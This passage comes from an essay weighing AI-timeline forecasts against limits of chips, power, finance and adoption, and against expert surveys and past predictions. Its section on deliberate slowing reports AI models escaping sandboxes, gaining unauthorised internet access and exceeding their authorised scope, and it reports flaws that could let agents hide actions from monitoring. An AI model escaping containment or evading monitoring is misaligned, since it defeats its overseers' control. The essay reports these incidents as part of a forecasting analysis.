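After that, the two companies could grow only about as fast as chip production. You estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so growing fourfold a year would require the industry to triple its spending annually. He thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. He doesn't expect progress to stop, because companies could still improve their models with a fixed amount of computing power, and even constant spending would keep adding chips.

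This limit would arrive too late to affect the 2028 forecast. It could slow the development of better models after about 2029, which is when forecasts of a later takeoff require that growth to continue. The 2035 forecast depends on total AI thought worldwide, which doesn't change when one company rents another's chips, except for a one-time gain if those chips weren't already running language models.

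### Electricity

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. In the IEA projection that Sharma uses, this doubles to about 110 gigawatts by 2030.

OpenAI's disclosures give a rough figure for the power AI needs. At the end of 2025 the company had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. By You's estimate, that equals 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 needed about 22 gigawatts. A stock 400 times larger would need 8,900 gigawatts, nearly two and a half times all the electricity the world now uses.

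Newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. These rates equal growth of 3.3 and 2.3 times a year, so computing per watt has improved about 1.43 times a year at the largest sites. The power needed at the end of 2034 depends heavily on whether this continues:

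| Yearly gain in computing per watt | Power for 400 times the computing of mid-2026 | Compared with the world's present electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,900 gigawatts | 245% |
| 1.2 times | 1,900 gigawatts | 52% |
| 1.3 times | 960 gigawatts | 26% |
| 1.43 times | 430 gigawatts | 12% |

Even 430 gigawatts would be hard to supply, because most of the growth would come at the end. In 2034 alone AI would need about 130 gigawatts more than the year before, or 1,100 terawatt-hours a year. That is most of the largest increase in world electricity generation in any year so far, about 1,500 terawatt-hours. If efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.2 a year, AI would probably run out of power well before passing humanity in arithmetic.

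The IEA's projection is a smaller obstacle if growth is slower than in the central case, where AI chips would need about twice the IEA's total in mid-2030. The slowest growth that still meets the 2035 deadline is just over twofold a year, and at that rate the chips would need about 90 gigawatts in mid-2030. The remaining 20 gigawatts of the IEA's total wouldn't be enough for everything else data centres do, but there would be enough power if the projection turned out to be modestly too low.

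Before 2028, the difficulty is getting power to particular places. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, so most of those that will open in 2027 are already under construction. A company can also look for power in several places at once. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's partners are building 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at five sites, several of them with developers that already had land, permits and power connections. Local power delays could hold back one company for a few months, but would be unlikely to hold back every company.

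### Money

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, going from 22 to 430 gigawatts would cost about $20 trillion, or $2.4 trillion a year, not counting the cost of replacing old chips.

In the spring, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026. In October, they planned to spend $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase.

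Spending by the four largest cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year. If it kept growing at that rate from $730 billion, it would reach $2.1 trillion in 2028 and $6.1 trillion in 2030, more than 5% of the world's present output. So the recent rate could perhaps last until 2028 or 2029, but not until 2035 unless AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

The companies are already running short of spare cash. Epoch AI (2026) fitted trends to the accounts of these four companies and Oracle, and found that cash from their operations was growing only 23% a year. If those trends continued, investment would exceed it in about the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in that quarter, meaning they invested more than their operations brought in. Epoch AI had projected this for early 2027 at Google and the third quarter of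 2027 at Meta. Google's result was partly due to a European fine and the cost of stocking chips for sale, so it may not be the start of a lasting deficit.

*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's owner, fell almost 13% in a day, erasing $500 billion of market value, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) attributes some of investors' anxiety to the older businesses that pay for the chips. Google's search advertising is growing more slowly, partly because AI is drawing people away from it.

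Companies can borrow when their own cash doesn't cover their spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their own cash will cover.

Younger AI companies can also borrow, with help from suppliers. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. The largest part, $34.5 billion, goes to a separate company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75%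 interest on most of this protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This seems right for 2027, since investors have already committed much of the money. It is less convincing for 2030, because the financing relies on companies like Broadcom and Google to guarantee others' loans. Google had negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion in the third quarter and had promised $924 billion in future purchases. It can't keep guaranteeing much larger loans unless AI starts to pay for itself.

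Whether investment in AI keeps growing depends on revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Their combined revenue is about a tenth of what the four largest investors plan to spend in 2026, though much of that spending serves other customers. If the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in the autumn of 2028. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than that, but no company has kept up such growth from so large a base.

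Financial analysts instead expect spending to level off, at about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. If spending stayed constant, purchases of computing power would grow only as fast as chips became more cost-effective, by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 a year.

By a rough calculation, this would leave the stock of AI chips at the end of 2034, the forecast's deadline, at a quarter or less of what AI needs to match human arithmetic at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. The stock tripled in 2025, so the calculation assumes that chips bought in the past year make up two thirds of it. It also assumes that purchases grow 2.5-fold in the year to mid-2027 and then by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 each year. The stock would then be about 50 to 100 times larger at the end of 2034 than in mid-2026.

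Counting completed tasks gives the opposite answer. Matching the number of employed people would take 60 to 600 times as many digital workers as there were in early 2026. If better algorithms also cut the cost of running each worker by two-thirds every year, and companies used the savings to run more copies, AI would reach that level by about spring 2030 even with constant spending.

The analysts' forecast may also be too low. Their consensus for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). They had underestimated spending by a third with less than a year to go, so they could easily be wrong about 2030. Spending could also fall short of their forecast if investors lose patience.

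### Adoption

People have to find work for billions of AI copies, and this may take much longer than building the chips. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then at Princeton, made the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and making the changes needed to use those products. These changes are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because firms have to reorganise their work, retrain staff and decide who is responsible when something goes wrong.

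Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities improve quickly. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their factories around electric power, which took about 40 years.

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Census Bureau. New technologies often spread along an S-curve, on which the odds of adoption, p/(1 − p), grow by a constant factor each year. If that factor stays at its current value of about 1.46, half of firms will use AI after another three and a half years, and 90% after about nine. Two data points are too few to establish a curve, and a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI very little. But the figures suggest that adoption will take years, at least for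 basic use, rather than the several decades electricity took.

Workers' answers fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,106 employed adults in July. A fifth said AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. However, AI mostly helped with part of a task. Among people who design software, 10% said AI did all or nearly all of that task, and the share was below 7% for each of the other nine tasks surveyed. About one in six tasks done with AI took longer than before.

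AI has saved workers a little time so far. In a separate survey, reported in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about a third of workers who used AI at work said it cut one or two hours from their tasks. Most people used it for tasks such as looking up information and writing messages, which is far from leaving their thinking to agents.

Still, the number of users is a poor guide to how much thinking AI does. The share of US firms using AI grew about 1.35-fold a year, while the world's token traffic grew roughly tenfold, so most of the increase in traffic must have come from people and firms using AI more heavily than before. One programmer running agents all day can use more tokens than thousands of people who ask occasional questions, so AI thought could exceed human thought while most firms still use AI only a little.

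Slow adoption matters even less if AI works mainly on AI research, because an AI company doesn't have to wait for its customers to reorganise. It can give a new model research tasks as soon as training finishes, and its own staff decide how much to trust the results. If this led to AI that outperformed the best lawyers, the 2028 forecast would come true even if no law firm used it.

AI research could also supply much of the thinking in the 2035 forecast. If the leading companies controlled 80% of the world's chips and used half of them to run AI researchers, this work would use 40% of total capacity, twice the share that puts the central crossover in the autumn of 2034. But that would leave only half of their chips for experiments, training and customers, and customers ultimately pay for the chips. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore still applies indirectly, because a company can't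 spend trillions of dollars on its own research for long if the rest of the economy is slow to buy what it makes.

### Deliberate slowing

Christiano assumed that nobody would slow AI down much on purpose, as did Lifland and colleagues. In 2026 companies did slow down, but only briefly.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Part of the pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

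In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws.

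More pauses are quite possible. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found further weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

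Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. But by November Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Shelving GPT-6.1 seems to have delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than years.

Pauses of two weeks have little effect on the 2028 forecast, but longer ones could lower it substantially because the deadline is so close. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that superhuman AI arrives during 2027, spread evenly over the year, each month of delay removes about four percentage points, and a six-month pause would reduce the chance to 25%. The chance would fall further if arrival was most likely late in the year, as it would be if research was speeding up.

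The 2028 forecast requires only one company to succeed, so a pause by the leader alone would delay superhuman autonomous AI by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. A longer delay would require every company close to the goal to pause. Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* tried to address this problem by calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise limits the pace of progress. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

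The US government has refused to impose a slowdown. Donald Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. Another major incident could change the government's position, and an American slowdown would cover most of the leading companies. Chinese developers would probably need time to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest, though comparing single sites gives only a rough idea of the gap between the two countries.

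The 2035 forecast is much less sensitive to pauses in training. Companies kept buying chips during the August and September pauses, and their spending for the quarter set a record. Chips not being used for training can run existing models, so a pause could increase the amount of AI thinking for a while. OpenAI's September pause also stopped its staff from running its most advanced models, but customers could still use the released ones.

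Governments could substantially delay the date when AI thought exceeds human thought only by restricting chips, data centres or electricity. In the central case for arithmetic, AI capacity passes humanity's around the end of 2032. Halting all new chips for one year would move that date to the end of 2033, and a two-year halt would move it to about the end of 2034, the forecast's deadline.

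## Expert surveys, forecasting platforms and past predictions

Most of the forecasters quoted so far work at AI companies or study the arrival of advanced AI full time. Broader groups of researchers and experienced forecasters expect it later, mostly between 2030 and 2050. Their dates vary widely with the wording of the question, and some of their short-term forecasts have already proved too cautious.

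### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has put almost the same questions to AI researchers since 2016. The main one concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it.

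The latest survey answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% responded, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. The equivalent date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

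These researchers answered two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they might well give an earlier date now that AI can do much longer tasks.

The 2023 survey comes closest to giving a probability for the 2028 forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027. This is a harder standard than the 2028 forecast sets, because "every task" includes physical work and the machines must also be cheaper than people. The surveyed researchers might have given the 2028 forecast more than 10%.

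AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* explains that this means machines could do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2024 answers, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the 50% date for all tasks.

That gap is strange because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps respondents took "task" to mean something short and well defined, and "occupation" to mean a whole job, including long projects and difficult customers. In that case, the 2042 forecast for tasks may be too early. If respondents instead thought about how long society would take to replace every worker, the 2098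 forecast for occupations is too late. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, advises readers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

The choice of respondents probably matters less than the wording of the questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. But staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts recruits respondents. Grace also found that people who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023 and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner.

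A newer but much smaller survey got a different answer by using a lower standard. In early October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years.

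The respondents were more cautious about superintelligence, which Cybernews defined as AI considerably better than the best experts in a wide range of fields. Only 5.9%, or about six people, thought it already existed. Another 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would require a scientific breakthrough. This definition is closer to the 2028 forecast than the AGI definition is, so the survey supports that forecast much less than the AGI figures alone might suggest.

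### Panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a poll from 20 April to 11 May. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a system has to meet three conditions:

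- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.
- It is commercially available.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and expected it in 2050 if it did. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

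People often quote the experts' 50% date of 2050 without mentioning that it assumes AGI will arrive this century. If there is a 20% chance that it won't, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived is around 2057. This is a rough interpolation between the experts' 50% date and their 75% date of 2065. Their 25% date was 2039, so the overall chance of AGI by then is about 20%. Their chance of arrival before 2028 must be smaller, and is probably much smaller.

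The panel's definition makes its date somewhat later than it would be under the 2028 forecast's criteria. A system that one company used in secret in 2027 could fulfil the 2028 forecast, but it wouldn't meet the panel's definition until the company sold it at an acceptable price and most panelists were convinced. However, the panel's definition is easier to meet in one respect, because it requires AI to beat only the 90th percentile rather than the best people. Differences like these might explain a few years of the two-decade gap, but the gap exists mainly because the panel expects slower progress.

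The dates are much earlier on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise forecasts. In July 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,800 people put the first "weakly general AI" in August 2028, and that of about 1,900 put the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a conversation test, do well on a language puzzle and school-leaving maths, and learn an old video game. The stronger version must pass a harder conversation test, show broad knowledge and programming skill, and assemble a model car.

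Neither Metaculus question requires AI to beat the best humans, so the August 2028 date is little evidence for or against the 2028 forecast. The October 2032 date is also hard to interpret. Robots' trouble with the model car might delay it until after AI has overtaken people at cognitive work, or a system might pass every test and still be worse at law than a good lawyer.

Participants in a 2025 AI Digest forecasting survey gave the earliest dates for a demanding standard. Their median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

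| Who answered | When | What AI must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest participants | 2025 | Beat humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | Pass four tests, one of them physical | October 2032 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals at an affordable price | 2047, if before 2100 |
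| AI experts on the same panel | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Make every occupation automatable | 2098 |

The harder standards in the table do not always have later dates. Beating professionals at non-physical work should be easier than beating everyone at every task, yet its date is later. So the date depends on who is asked as well as on the question, at least when the groups are as different as these.

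### Ten probabilities multiplied together

Another way to estimate a date is to list everything that has to happen first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for an essay contest. By transformative AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and that companies have deployed at scale. They give each of ten steps a probability, on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded:

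| Step | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
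| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities and get 0.4%. They admit that this method is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and ten at 90% give only 35%.

People sometimes object that the steps aren't independent, but the method doesn't require them to be. The probability that A and B both happen is always

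P(A) × P(B given A).

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps works only if each later probability takes full account of the earlier successes, which is hard to do by intuition. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that advanced AI is easy to build, in which case each of five steps has a 90% chance of success. Otherwise each has a 35% chance. Averaged over both possibilities, each step has a 46% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 2%. The true chance that all five succeed is 12%, because success at the early steps makes it more likely that AI is easy to build and that the later steps will succeed too.

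Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this. They assume that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories far faster than today's world does, but would also face more regulation and a greater risk of war. They are right to include regulation and war, because dependence between steps can lower the total as well as raise it. But 60% for robots still seems low for a world in which AI can already do an engineer's work for less than $25 an hour and there are up to 17 years left to improve the robots.

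The cost step lowers the overall probability the most, and it has held up poorly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. They are very uncertain whether AI would need as much. If it did, matching one human would take at least 100,000 H100s, and each chip could cost no more than 0.025 cents an hour to meet the $25 limit.

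Today's systems do a growing share of skilled work with less than a ten-millionth of that amount of arithmetic. 01.me's price for an AI employee on Gemini 3.1 Pro is about $4 an hour over a normal working month. That system can't do a whole job, so its price doesn't prove that AGI will be cheap. But if the first expert-level AI costs $3,000 an hour, as in Greenblatt's example, and algorithms and hardware together cut its cost by a factor of 4.5 each year, it would cost less than $25 an hour after a little over three years.

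Raising the cost step to 80% increases the total from 0.4% to 2%. Raising robots and chip production to 90% each brings it to about 6%. A reader who also thinks the results of 2026 justify 90% for algorithms and 80% for fast learning gets 18%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that readers would struggle to get above 10%, which may have been fair in 2023 but is much less so now.

The essay is also a weak argument against the 2028 forecast, because it explicitly treats expensive superhuman AGI as an easier goal than the one it assesses. The 2028 forecast doesn't require robots, low costs or large-scale deployment. Without those three steps, multiplying the remaining estimates gives about 9% by 2043, or 24% if nothing derails progress. Those odds are still low, but they now depend mainly on the 40% estimate for fast learning, which is close to Karpathy's worry about continual learning.

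### Predictions that came too early

Musk has named dates often enough to leave a record:

| Date of statement | AI surpasses any single human | AI surpasses all humans combined |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 2025 | 2029 |
| December 2024 | End of 2025 | Perhaps 2027 or 2028 |
| January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 |
| July 2026 | | About 2031 |
| August 2026 | End of 2027, for anything digital | |

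Between March 2024 and August 2026, his date for surpassing any single human moved about two years later, so arrival was nearly as far away at the end of the period as at the beginning. The 2025 date clearly failed, since the best system from that year that METR measured had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. The later dates are still unresolved. His date for surpassing all humans combined has also moved about two years later, after briefly moving earlier.

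Car companies made a similar mistake with self-driving. Allyn-Feuer recalls that several promised highly automated cars by 2021, and that he predicted in 2016 that they would fail because of the many kinds of rare situations on the road. He chose this example to show his own good judgement, but it is still a useful warning about AI that does well on most cases and badly on rare ones.

*AI 2027* did considerably better. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Later estimates put the pace at 70–90%. If events had continued at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace since its publication in April 2025, its main milestones would arrive on these dates:

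| Pace | Superhuman coder (March 2027 in the story) | AI surpasses all humans (about December 2027 in the story) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Spring 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 70% | January 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 90% | June 2027 | Spring 2028 |

Even at 90% of the scenario's pace, AI surpasses all humans a few months after the 2028 deadline, because the scenario itself meets that deadline only narrowly. Assuming a constant pace is crude, though, because most of the scenario's speed comes from automated research, which hadn't started in 2025. Slow progress that year therefore doesn't show how fast that stage would go. The forecasters also graded their own predictions, and someone else might have been stricter.

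### Predictions that came too late

Experts have also greatly overestimated how long AI advances would take, most clearly in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers thought AI was 22 years from proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, as VentureBeat reports. They put it 27 years from solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize.

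OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 appear to have met the first of these standards about 19 years early, although journals have not yet judged most of them. OpenAI's proof that a fluid can develop a singularity concerns one of the Millennium problems. If the proof passes review, the second estimate was wrong by about 24 years.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that one quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. A median does not show disagreement this large, and the people at one end of the range may have understood the field much better than the rest.

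The panel also underestimated AI's progress in programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult coding problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI had exceeded most panelists' near-term expectations on benchmarks.

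The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are easier to check. When the spring 2026 poll opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Both forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR first reported in 2025. On 8 May, before the poll closed, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, already close to what both groups expected by the end of the year.

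Their longer forecast looks worse. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster chose 2028. Eight hours is only 1.4 doublings from Mythos Preview's result, which would take about nine months at METR's slowest estimate of one doubling every 196 days. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is about a fifth of that, as Mythos Preview's was, it has already reached eight hours.

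These errors are good evidence that the panel's date for AGI is too late, but they don't show by how much. Solving a coding problem is much easier than outperforming professionals in every occupation, and an expert may expect rapid progress on benchmarks to translate slowly into useful work.

Participants in the AI Digest survey expected AI to surpass humans at every cognitive task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". The participants were about right on benchmarks for 2025, but they underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much public attention AI would get. Customers don't usually pay for benchmark scores, so the revenue mistake suggests that AI was becoming useful faster than even these forecasters expected.

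Experts have slowly been revising their views in the same direction. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the institute's panel added 0.20 points to its expected rating of AI's importance by 2040, on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters added 0.39. The scale puts electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with confidence in either forecast.

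### Incentives and short records

An AI company that promises superintelligence soon may find it easier to attract investors, customers and staff. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". This incentive is a good reason to discount Altman's and Musk's dates when they give no calculation, but a weaker reason to discount a forecast whose steps are published, because anyone can check them.

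People from AI companies don't always make the forecasts that a sceptic would expect from their incentives. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI when he argued that transformative AGI was very unlikely by 2043. Jacob Coxon obviously wasn't trying to sell Anthropic's products when, as Alliancy reports, he resigned from the company in September 2026 and said he feared that humanity might disappear before the end of the decade.

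Forecasters also have incentives to predict late dates. An academic who wrongly predicts superintelligence for next year may look foolish to colleagues, while one who predicts it for 2050 will probably have retired before anyone can check. A commentator known for doubting AI may lose readers by changing his mind. Marcus, though, has offered to stake a million dollars on his doubts, a larger commitment than most people on either side have made.

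Money can also influence the people who run surveys. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that funding for this work has been easy to find, so her group has little reason to please any one funder. She adds that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 paying respondents to reduce bias and then introduce bias on purpose. Her argument against deliberate bias is persuasive, but people who chose to study AI risk may still let their own assumptions shape the questions unintentionally.

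Two or three years of predictions provide limited evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a forecaster's predictions for the next year come true 60% of the time or 10% of the time. One miss lowers the probability of the 60% rate from 50% to 31%, and a second, independent miss lowers it to 16%. Musk named 2025 in both March and December 2024, but those were two versions of one prediction, so they count as a single miss.

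The direction in which a forecaster's dates move can be more informative than one hit or miss, because a reader can adjust for dates that always move the same way. Musk's dates have moved later by nearly a year each year, while the date from the researchers AI Impacts surveyed moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, to 2042. If the researchers' date kept moving at its latest rate, five years earlier per year, it would reach 2032 by the end of 2026, close to Metaculus's date for general AI. A single year's change is too little to establish that rate, but it would be surprising if a new survey still produced 2042.

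Forecasters have had several years to compare their predictions of benchmark scores and task lengths with the results. But the 2028 forecast depends most on what happens after AI takes over AI research, and nobody has yet been able to check a prediction about that. An accurate forecast of coding scores is only weak evidence that the same forecaster would be right about it.
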